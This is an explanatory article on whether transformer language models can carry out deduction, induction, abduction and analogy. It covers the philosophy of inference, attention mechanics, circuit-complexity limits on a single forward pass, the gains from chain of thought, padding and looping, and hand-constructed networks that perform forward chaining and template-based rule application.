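# Whether transformers can carry out deduction, induction, abduction and analogy

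## The four kinds of inference and what an attention layer computes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, sends the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Only attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and each head's output is a weighted sum of vectors. Inference is the step from premises or observations to a further claim that they support. Its kinds include deduction, induction, abduction and analogy. Philosophers have disputed since the 1980s whether networks that pass along weighted sums can explain inference. The transformer, which dates from 2017, has made the dispute more concrete because researchers can write down exactly what each layer computes and intervene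 on it.

### Four kinds of inference

Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If the library never opens on Mondays and today is Monday, then the library is shut. Induction goes from examples to a general rule or to the next case. For example, the bus has come late every morning this month, so it will come late tomorrow. Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a late train, which leads people to suppose the signals have failed. Analogy applies the relations found in one domain to another. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through may guess that a thin wire lets less current through.

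The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", obtained the first three kinds from a single argument by moving its parts around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Sanders Peirce* sets out his scheme with an urn of balls:

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All balls in this urn are red (rule). These balls come from this urn (case). | These balls are red (result). |
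| Induction | These balls are red (result). These balls come from this urn (case). | All balls in this urn are red (rule). |
| Abduction | All balls in this urn are red (rule). These balls are red (result). | These balls come from this urn (case). |

Only the deduction is valid. The abductive pattern is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as Abe and colleagues note, because the red balls may have come from another urn. The same conclusion is an error if the reasoner presents it as certain but can be a good guess if presented as a hypothesis, so a fair test of abduction has to specify which is required. Peirce used a looser definition of deduction, which also included the step from "60 per cent of the balls in the urn are red" to "60 per cent of this random sample are red". The strict definition excludes this step because the sample can easily have a different proportion of red balls.

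Later in life, Peirce treated the three kinds as phases of one method. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what else would follow from it, and induction checks those consequences against experience. On this view, abduction seldom works alone, because a reasoner has to derive what a hypothesis implies to tell whether it explains anything.

"Abduction" also covers two different tasks. Peirce mostly meant forming explanatory hypotheses, whereas modern philosophers mostly mean choosing the best explanation among candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his schema, in which a surprising fact C is observed, C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this yields no new idea, because the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise.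 Similarly, a model that picks the right explanation from a list has been given the hypothesis, so the test doesn't show whether it could have formed one itself.

Analogy fits Peirce's scheme badly. He hesitated between calling it induction over the properties of things and conjecture from similarity. The psychologist Dedre Gentner counts it as inductive because its conclusions aren't guaranteed, but it is distinguished by the mapping it makes between two domains. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The reasoner pairs the objects of a familiar domain with those of a new one according to their roles, finds a fact about the first that has no counterpart yet in the second, and infers that it holds there too. The support for such an inference can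 be slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets may have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis.

People also have trouble finding relational matches. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue for a course of action by comparing it with a well-known film. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent found and used the film's story, compared with 30 per cent when only the relations matched. A transformer's attention head retrieves by similarity, so it faces the same difficulty.

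### One layer, step by step

At each position i of the text the transformer keeps a running vector xᵢ, called the residual stream. An attention head owns three matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and multiplies each position's vector by all three:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q  kⱼ = xⱼW_K  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

The results are the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head compares its query with the key at every position j by taking their dot product, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, which keeps the numbers in a workable range:

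sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called the softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the head then adds up the values in those proportions:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

In a language model, the sums include only the current position and the ones before it. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head multiplies its output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

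The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (for instance, replacing negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The non-linear function lets a single unit of the MLP compute "A and B". If a is 1 when statement A is true and 0 when it is false, and b is defined the same way for statement B, then max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 when both statements are true and 0 otherwise.

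Apart from some rescaling, a layer adds to the residual stream what its heads have fetched from other positions and what its MLP has computed at the current one. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes the result as a superposition, a single vector that holds the contributions of many components. A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, produces one next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can take only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

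### The objection that a weighted sum cannot be an inference

Taken literally, the objection is about linear maps. A linear map's output for two inputs together is the sum of its outputs for each alone. If it returns 0 for "A alone" and 0 for "B alone", it must also return 0 for "A and B", so it cannot represent that both premises hold. If a transformer only computed sums with fixed weights, it could not apply even the rule "if A and B, then C".

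A more serious version comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), and it would stand even if every component were non-linear. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. Because the rule depends only on form, it also covers "C and D" and expressions of any complexity in either slot. The other machine is a network with a node labelled "A and B" and a node labelled "A", wired so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. It also gets from "A and B" to A, but the node labelled "A and B" does not contain the node labelled "A" as a part, and the wiring between them gives no reason to expect a similar connection for C and D. The labels are also misleading, because only the human reader sees an "and" in them and the network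 would run the same without them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn used this to make an argument about minds. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and held that only representations built from reusable parts explain it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of the topic, stresses that they meant a property of representations as well as of behaviour.

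*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends this position and applies it to inference. A symbolic system that moves from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" to "someone introduced Bill to Claire" does so by replacing one part of a structure, so by default it can also reach "Ann introduced someone to Claire". A network that makes the first inference is not guaranteed to make the second. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that nothing in the architecture explains why a network would behave systematically, even when it does. They do not claim that networks cannot behave this way.

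Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 on thousands of miniature languages. In these languages, some invented words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The model is given a few examples of a new language and must then apply the operations to a word that appears in them only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples and generated 100 new query strings. The model got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 right under none. On one string its accuracy was 62 per cent when the held-out colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference. It had been trained on operations whose outputs were two to eight discs long, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or once. Goodale and Mascarenhas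 also trained new models without any rule of length four, and these could not reliably handle that length even though they had been trained on lengths three and five.

That is strong evidence that this model had not acquired the general operation, but weaker evidence about transformers as a class, since it comes from one small architecture and one training scheme, with variations.

### Attention as a lookup

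Taken literally, the objection is wrong because of the softmax. For given weights α, a head's output is a linear function of the values, but the head computes those weights from the input, through products of queries and keys and then an exponential. The layer as a whole is therefore not a fixed linear map. Its matrices stay the same from one text to the next, but which positions feed into which depends on the text.

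Suppose a text states that Ann has the key, Ben has the map, Carla has the lamp and Dev has the coin, and then goes on "Ben has the". Suppose also that earlier processing has left, at each of the four objects, a record of its owner, and that a head's keys encode the owner and its values the object. The query at the last position encodes "Ben". Let the matching key score 8 and the three others 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the match gets a weight of

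2,981 / (2,981 + 3) ≈ 0.999

and the output is almost exactly the vector for "map". With "Carla" in place of "Ben" in the last clause, the same matrices deliver "lamp". This is retrieval by matching, much as a program looks up an entry in a table.

Now let the text mention 1,000 owners, of whom 999 do not match. The scores are as before, but the weight of the match falls to

2,981 / (2,981 + 999) ≈ 0.75

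A quarter of the output now comes from positions that have nothing to do with Ben. To raise the weight to 0.99, the matching key would have to score about 11.5. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1, and the score margin needed for a clean lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of competing keys. If the other 999 values point in many different directions, "map" still stands out clearly, and a later MLP may sharpen it. But if they all hold the same object, that object makes up a quarter of the output.

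Ties are another problem, because an attention head averages the contents of positions that match equally well. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) explains attention through RASP, a programming language that splits it into selecting the positions that meet a condition and averaging the values they hold. If the selected positions hold 10 and 20, the average is 15, which neither position contained. If Ben has both a map and a compass, a head that matches both returns a mixture of the two, whereas a step of logic would need two separate results. To keep the results separate, a model has to use different heads or distinguish the positions by another feature in their keys.

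Dhayalkar interprets an attention layer as approximate symbol processing, in which keys act as roles ("the owner"), values act as their fillers ("the map"), and attention recovers the filler from the role. He argues that the approximation is good when the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles and the attention weights concentrate on a few positions. These conditions often do not hold in trained models, and he suggests that the resulting interference explains logical errors such as confusing one variable with another. This is an interpretation of the algebra, and measurements would be needed to show whether a given model's errors arise this way.

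The lookup answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. It supplies something their network of labelled nodes lacked, a single operation that applies to Ben, Carla or anybody else whose name the keys can encode. But a model does not have to use that operation. Training could equally well produce a head that works only for the names in the training data, which is roughly how the model with the coloured discs behaved.

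*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa that symbols offer no full guarantee either. A machine may compute over the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still follow a program that allows some combinations but not their counterparts. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that such a machine is possible, but answer that building it takes an extra restriction, whereas gaps in a network need no special arrangement. Their reply has some force if the aim is to explain why human minds have no such gaps, but it matters less to the question of what transformers can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted that a network can implement a symbolic architecture, so we have to examine a particular network to find out whether it does.

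### Three questions and five tests

"Can transformers reason?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether weights exist with which a transformer performs a given inference. A proof can settle this, as can a network with hand-set weights. The second is whether training finds such weights. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers train small models on known rules and examine what they have learned. The third is whether today's language models contain such weights, and answering it requires studying those models themselves. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, because training may not find weights that exist in theory, and a small model trained only on logic puzzles may learn something that a model trained on the internet never does.

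Correct answers also do not prove that a model made the inference, because it may have used a shortcut, which is a statistical cue that predicts the right answers in the training data. Five tests help distinguish inference from shortcuts.

- The result depends on form and not on content. A model that concludes from "all dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a dog" that Rex is a mammal may simply know about dogs. Given "all dogs are reptiles", it should conclude that Rex is a reptile.
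- It holds for unseen symbols. The inference should survive new names and invented words, and no name should work better than another, as green worked better than yellow in the experiment with coloured discs.
- Intermediate conclusions are represented. If A implies B and B implies C, a model that gets from A to C by way of B should hold B in some form along the way. For abduction the corresponding item is a candidate hypothesis with its consequences, and for analogy it is the pairing of the two domains.
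- They are causally used. This was already Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition: a system that contains structured expressions but whose operation does not depend on their structure did not count for them as a symbolic machine.
- The goal selects the steps. With the same facts and rules but a different question, the model should carry out different steps. Inference that passes this test is "goal-directed", a term that implies nothing about wishes or plans.

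Deduction does not require passing the last test. Forward chaining derives every consequence of the facts until it reaches the answer, and its steps are valid even though the question plays no part in choosing them. Backward chaining is goal-directed because it starts from the question and looks for rules that would answer it.

Intermediate conclusions can be explicit in a model's activations or in the text it writes. Activations are the numbers the model computes during a forward pass, and people need special tools to see the conclusions there. When the model writes its conclusions out as text and then reads them back as input, the text is called a chain of thought. This text may omit a step that the model holds internally, or include a step that plays no part in its answer.

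Researchers need tools to interpret a model's activations, and three are common in this field. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as an intermediate conclusion, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another input, and measures the effect on the output. If the output shifts towards the answer for the other input, the activation carries information that the answer depends on.

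In ablation, a researcher sets the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero or to its average and records what the model can no longer do. If the model loses an ability, the ability depended on the component in some way, but this does not show that the component performs the inference.

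## Proofs about what a fixed number of layers can infer

One attention head can carry out a lookup, and one MLP can check whether two premises both hold. A deduction may need hundreds of such steps, each depending on the one before, but a model has a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists have studied how much inference fits into a single forward pass by comparing transformers with logic circuits, an older and better understood model of computation. Their results concern whether any choice of weights would let a transformer carry out a given inference in one pass.

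### Transformers as shallow circuits

A logic circuit passes a string of bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many operations must happen one after another. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

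TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family of circuits can solve when its depth stays the same for inputs of any length and its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A simple procedure must also be able to generate the circuits. A machine with enough processors working in parallel could solve any of these problems in constant time. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where each step may depend on the one before. P contains all of TC0, and most researchers believe that it contains much more, but this is still an open problem, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

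Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. They assumed logarithmic precision, which means that the number of bits in each of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. That is enough to store a position in the text, since 20 bits can number a million tokens. Such proofs usually replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits together, so a fixed number of layers yields a circuit of fixed depth. The averaging in the attention heads requires majority gates.

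Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number whatever the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with this fixed precision, the model can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0 because its circuits have no majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot compute whether most of their input bits are 1 once the input is long enough.

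### Why deduction from simple rules exceeds the limit

A Horn clause is a rule of the form "if A₁ and ... and Aₙ, then B". The problem is to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and Horn clauses given in a text. For example, E follows from the facts A, B and D and the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E", because the first rule gives C and the second then gives E. An ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently by forward chaining, which applies the rules in rounds. Each round adds at least one new statement or ends the search, so there are never more rounds than statements, and the problem is in P.

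Horn deduction is also P-complete, meaning that any other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The translation describes the run of a computer program in Horn clauses, such as "if the program is at instruction 7 at step 50 and memory cell 3 holds 1, then the program is at instruction 9 at step 51". The input supplies the facts, and the question is whether "the program answers yes" follows. A fixed-depth transformer that decided every Horn problem in one pass could therefore decide every problem in P, which is impossible unless TC0 equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal list Horn deduction and solving systems of linear equations among the problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve if the two classes differ.

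The theorem concerns the worst case and inputs that grow without limit. Any given model must get some Horn problems wrong, but these might be rare or far longer than any text it will ever see. A model that answered 99.9 per cent of problems correctly at every length would not contradict the theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. The limit arises because a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of stages, not because it uses weighted sums. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel architecture would face similar limits.

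### Abduction, analogy and induction in their general forms

Horn deduction is easy compared with many other inference problems. When the premises can contain "or" and "not" without restriction, even deciding whether they can all be true together is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and researchers generally believe that none exists (the conjecture that P differs from NP).

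Abduction is harder. In its logical form, the reasoner has background knowledge and an observation. An explanation is a set of elementary statements, or denials of such statements, that is consistent with the background knowledge and together with it entails the observation. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that deciding whether any explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*. This class lies one level above NP because there are many candidate explanations and checking even one is hard. With 20 statements that a hypothesis might include or leave out, there are more than a million candidates, and checking one means establishing that the observation holds in every situation that the candidate and the background knowledge allow.

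Analogy in Gentner's sense requires pairing the objects in two domains so that as much of their relational structure as possible is preserved. Two domains of ten objects each allow 3,628,800 complete pairings. Finding the best pairing is NP-hard.

The general problem of induction has no solution. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so a reasoner needs a way to choose among them. One formal ideal is to choose the shortest program that outputs the examples, but no method can always find it. If one could, a program of ten thousand characters could use it to search for a string whose shortest program has more than a million characters, and print that string. The string would then have a program of only ten thousand characters, which is a contradiction.

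These limits apply to every reasoner with bounded resources, including people and conventional software. People still draw analogies and explain late trains because they consider few candidates and accept an answer that is good enough. A transformer's inability to solve general abduction is therefore not evidence that it cannot perform everyday abduction. The limit on Horn deduction is different because it applies to a single pass through a transformer but not to an ordinary computer.

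### How many steps fit into the layers

A chain of eight rules with one premise each runs from "if A, then B" to "if H, then I". If each layer follows one link, a transformer needs eight layers to determine whether A leads to I, and twice as many for a chain twice as long.

Joining known links is faster. If each rule sits at its own position, then in the first round the position that holds "A leads to B" looks up the one that holds "B leads to C" and stores "A leads to C". All the other positions do the same in parallel.

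| Round | Longest links known afterwards | Rules covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A to B, B to C, ..., H to I | 1 |
| 1 | A to C, B to D, ..., G to I | 2 |
| 2 | A to E, B to F, ..., E to I | 4 |
| 3 | A to I | 8 |

Three rounds replace eight, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 links. But saving rounds this way means the model derives and stores many links that are irrelevant to the question.

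Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how far this can go in a model that sees only earlier positions. In their task, the text lists pairs of numbers such as "27 35", in any order, and then gives a starting number, and the model must name the number a fixed number of steps further on. For L attention layers they obtained

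2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ number of steps ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

A transformer can follow 3 or 4 steps with three layers, 7 to 13 with four, and 15 to 40 with five. The first layer connects the two members of each pair. In each later layer, a position that holds a stretch of the chain can add another stretch at each end, so the stretch can at most triple in length. Only about half of it lies ahead of the starting number, which is why the count is divided by two. The order of the pairs determines where in the range a case falls, because no position can use a pair that comes later in the text.

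Tian and colleagues derived the bounds from a set of rules for how information spreads. In the first layer, the second member of a pair receives the first. In later layers, a position receives everything held at any earlier position that shares a number with it, and it keeps everything it receives. A real layer may not follow these rules. The rules also track only which numbers have reached the last position, not how the model picks the right one. Finally, a real vector can hold only so much information, and this limit mattered when Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models on three-step chains. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent with vectors of 512 numbers but 11.9 per cent with vectors of 128. On chains of five steps, one more than the upper bound allows, a three-layer model got 25.1 per cent right.

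A proof that doubling works in a fuller model of the transformer comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Their proof is about graphs: given a set of points and the arrows between them, the transformer has to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. The question whether A leads to I has the same form if each statement counts as a point and each one-premise rule as an arrow. For n points, their construction adds n³ blank tokens to the text, one for every triple of points. In each round, the position for the triple (i, k, j) checks whether the model already knows a path from i to k and another from k to j. The position for the pair (i, j) then checks whether this succeeded for any k. A round takes two layers and doubles the length of the paths found. With the layers needed for preparation and for reading off the answer, the total is

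18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula 32 layers suffice for 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The blank tokens put these figures in perspective. There would be about two million of them for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the second figure has no practical meaning.

Doubling does not extend to Horn clauses with several premises. Joining "if A, then B" to "if B, then C" gives another rule with one premise, but joining "if D and E, then A" to "if A and B, then C" gives "if D and E and B, then C", which is longer than either. After a few rounds, the rules can become very long, and there can be exponentially many of them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even if the number of layers grew as a power of log n, transformers could not decide every Horn problem unless P equals NC. NC is the class of problems that circuits can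 solve when their depth grows this slowly, and most researchers expect it to be smaller than P.

### What written steps add

A forward pass ends with the choice of a token, which the model then feeds back into the first layer, so every layer can build on the previous pass's result. If a pass through L layers allows L sequential steps, writing T tokens allows about L × T. A single token carries little information, but the model can attend to every earlier token, so the text also serves as memory.

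Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this into a proof by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out what the current cell contains. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position. Then it uses the same kind of attention lookup that found Ben's map to find the most recent step at which the machine was in that position, and reads off the symbol written then.

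How much the written steps help depends on their number:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0, as with none |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can decide, but no problem that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, including Horn deduction |
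| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can decide |

The first row reflects a correction to Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 bound, which left open a small gain from logarithmically many steps. Their 2025 paper, building on Li and colleagues, ruled out that gain. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many texts of length log n, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel to find the one the model would have written. In the second row, a finite-state machine reads its input once and tracks a limited number of states, such as which of five cups hides a ball.

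Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can compute the output of any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, even when the precision of its numbers is fixed. The model can write down the value of one gate after another, and each gate needs only values already in the text. Forward chaining suits this method because each pass only has to find a rule whose premises are all in the text and write down its conclusion. Li and colleagues also trained small models on four tasks, including circuit evaluation. On the three tasks thought to need serial computation, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out steps succeeded with few layers.

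The constructions behind the last three rows idealise attention to varying degrees. In the 2023 proof, a head gives all its weight to the best-matching positions. A softmax can come close to this for texts up to a given length, but in longer texts the weights on competing positions add up, as they did for the 999 non-matching owners. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a 2026 proof establishes the last row's result with ordinary softmax attention. The third row also implies an upper limit. If P differs from NP, a polynomial number of written steps is not enough for general abduction or for finding the best analogy. The proofs show what written steps make possible but leave open whether a given model's answer depends on the steps it has written.

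### Padding and looping

Writing is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time. Padding avoids this by adding blank tokens to the input, which give the model more positions to work in but no more sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The earlier theorem had shown only that they can solve no others. For instance, with n² blank tokens for a text of n tokens, the model can use one blank token for each pair of positions and check a condition on all pairs at once. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the result holds across different types of attention and model widths. With constant precision, padded transformers reach AC0 in the same way.

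A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds stages of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of repetitions grows as log n, a padded transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC1, whose circuits have a depth proportional to log n. These include the path problem above. If the repetitions grow as a high enough power of log n, the transformer can solve any given problem in NC. It still could not perform general Horn deduction unless NC equals P.

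*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses "latent thought" for serial computation that stays in vectors instead of passing through words. It cites a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations, so looping is at least as powerful as writing out steps for the same number of rounds. With log n rounds, looping can probably do more, since it solves the path problem while log n written tokens leave the model in TC0. This is likely because a written step passes on a single token, whereas a loop passes on a whole vector at every position. When an inference needs more serial steps than the model's layers provide, an ordinary transformer has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it writes, while a looped one can keep them in its activations.

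### Whether training finds the weights

An impossibility proof holds no matter how researchers train a model, but the constructions here use weights that a mathematician chose. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on examples, so it may produce a model that uses a shortcut instead of the constructed method.

In one experiment, the results of training came close to the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the combined effect of all those so far. Each doubling of the sequence length that a model could handle with at least 95 per cent accuracy required about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their construction that uses the fewest layers. Making the model wider instead helped very little. These figures come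 from the best of several training runs at each size, so they don't show how well a typical run does.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, cite a result that training a transformer to compute serial functions directly can take exponentially many iterations, while training it with written steps is efficient. In their experiments with Horn clauses, models could learn to answer directly when they also trained on written derivations.

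## Transformers with hand-set weights that carry out inference

Researchers can also set a transformer's weights by hand so that it performs one particular inference, and then trace every number through the layers. Such a network proves that the architecture can perform that inference. It also shows what a weighted sum contributes to a single step of deduction or induction.

### Forward chaining in three layers

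Suppose a text gives the facts A and B and the rules "if A, then C", "if B and C, then D" and "if D, then E", and the question is whether E follows. Each of the five statements A to E has its own position, and one number t in that position's vector records whether the network has established the statement. At the start, t is 1 for A and B and 0 for C, D and E. Assume that earlier layers have gathered the premises of each rule at the position of its conclusion.

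A single attention head reads the premises. Its key at each position is the statement's name, a vector with a 1 in that statement's place and 0 everywhere else. The query at D is a large multiple of the sum of the names for B and C. If this makes the scores 20 at B and C and 0 elsewhere, the softmax gives B and C almost exactly half the weight each. Similarly, C attends to A, and E attends to D. No rule leads to A or B, so each attends to itself. The value at every position is t, so the head's output, a, is the average of the premises' truth values.

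For a rule with k premises, a is 1 if all of them are true and at most 1 − 1/k if any is false. The MLP applies a threshold between the two cases. If no rule has more than K premises, it can update t as follows:

t_new = t + max(0, Ka − (K − 1) − t)

When all premises are true, the second term is 1 − t, which raises t from 0 to 1 or leaves it at 1. When any premise is false, the second term is 0. In the example, K is 2.

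| Layer | a at C | a at D | a at E | Established afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | A, B |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C, D, E |

After three layers, the only remaining step is to look up t at E. The attention head computes the fraction of premises that are true by averaging, and the non-linear MLP tests whether all of them are. In the first layer, for example, the head outputs ½ at D, which is not a truth value, and the MLP turns it into "not yet".

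This network stores its intermediate conclusions explicitly and uses them to derive later ones. If a researcher reset t at C to 0 after the first layer, the network would derive D one layer late, and t at E would still be 0 after the third layer. Swapping the names of the statements would change nothing. But the network derives C and D whatever the question is, so it performs forward chaining rather than goal-directed reasoning.

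The construction has weak points. If several rules share a conclusion, each rule needs its own position, and an extra layer is needed to mark the conclusion as true when any of them applies. A rule with 100 premises leaves little room for error, because one false premise lowers the average only to 0.99, so the stray weight on other positions has to stay well below 1 per cent. The update above also multiplies small errors by K in every layer, so a long derivation would need a steeper function that levels off at 0 and 1. The heads of a language model attend only to earlier positions, so each premise must come before its conclusion, as happens to be the case here.

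Smolensky and colleagues describe Tracr, a compiler that automatically translates a subset of RASP programs into transformer weights. RASP is the language that treats attention as selecting and averaging. Tracr gives each intermediate result its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, so that the results do not interfere. The longest chain of dependent operations determines how many layers the network needs.

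### A programming language for attention layers

The Horn network only marks statements as true. Other inferences require building new expressions, such as "z or not (u and v)" from "if u and v, then z". Smolensky and colleagues developed the Production System Language (PSL) for tasks like this. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. Cognitive scientists have long used this format to model human thought. In PSL, every position in the text has a set of variables, including its symbol, its place in the text and the slot it belongs to. A production finds a position whose variables meet the condition and copies some of their values to the position it is updating.

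A compiler turns each production into one attention layer. Each variable has a register, a block of each position's vector with one number for every possible value. The number for the current value is 1 and the rest are 0. The compiler writes the production's condition into the query and key matrices, so that the dot product of a query and a key counts how many of the required variables agree. A position meets a condition on three variables only if it scores 3. The compiler writes the action into the value matrix. The layer adds twice the value vector to the position's old vector and then keeps only the largest number in each register, so the new value, marked by a 2, replaces the old one, marked by a 1.

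Binding a variable means recording what it currently stands for. If x stands for "B C", the positions of B and C both have the entry x in their slot register. Smolensky and colleagues demonstrate this with a template that swaps two strings. Given an example in which "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", followed by the new input "F G V J K L", the network should write "J K L V F G".

It begins by analysing the text. V occurs in both inputs, so it is a fixed part of the template, and the strings on either side of it fill two slots, x and y. The example's output has the order y, V, x. To write the answer, the network alternates between two operations:

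- To start a slot, it finds out from the example's output which slot comes next and fetches that slot's first symbol from the new input. The output begins with y, so the first symbol is J.
- To continue a slot, it finds the symbol it has just written in the new input and copies the one after it. This adds K and then L.

L completes the slot, so the network starts the next one with V and then writes F and G. An induction head continues a slot by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The name "induction head" is misleading, since this copying is not inductive inference.

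With a different example in the text, the same weights apply a rule of logic. Given an example that turns "x => y" into "y or not x", the network turns "(u and v) => z" into "z or not (u and v)". It moves "(u and v)" as a unit, whatever symbols it contains. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine with a tape was sensitive to form in this way, unlike their network of labelled nodes. However, the network with these weights would also apply an invalid rule. If the example turned "x => y" into "y => x", it would reverse every conditional it was given.

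Filling a template is also a simple form of analogy, because the network pairs "J K L" with "D E" by role rather than resemblance. But the two cases come in the same format, so the network does not have to find which relations they share.

The compiled network differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways. Each head gives all its weight to one position, by default the leftmost perfect match, whereas a softmax would spread the weight over all the matches. The network has no MLPs, because it only copies symbols. One production has to look at later positions in the text. Each new position also inherits all the variables of the one before it, whereas a language model passes on only the chosen token. Templates can't repeat a symbol within an input or an output, so Smolensky and colleagues had to use several kinds of bracket and division sign to write the rule for cross-multiplying fractions.

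They also proved that PSL is Turing universal, so a PSL program exists for every function a computer can compute. The proof uses the positions of the text as the tape of a Turing machine and translates each of the machine's instructions into five productions. These update the symbol and the machine's state, move its reading head left or right, clear the old mark and copy the new state to all positions. The layers for all the instructions form one block, which repeats until nothing changes. In a second version, the instructions are written in the text, and a block of five layers can run any Turing machine.

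This result assumes a position for every tape cell the computation needs and a repetition for every step. It also assumes heads that each select exactly one position, which may be a later one. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers and cannot attend to later positions, so the limits on a single forward pass still apply to it.

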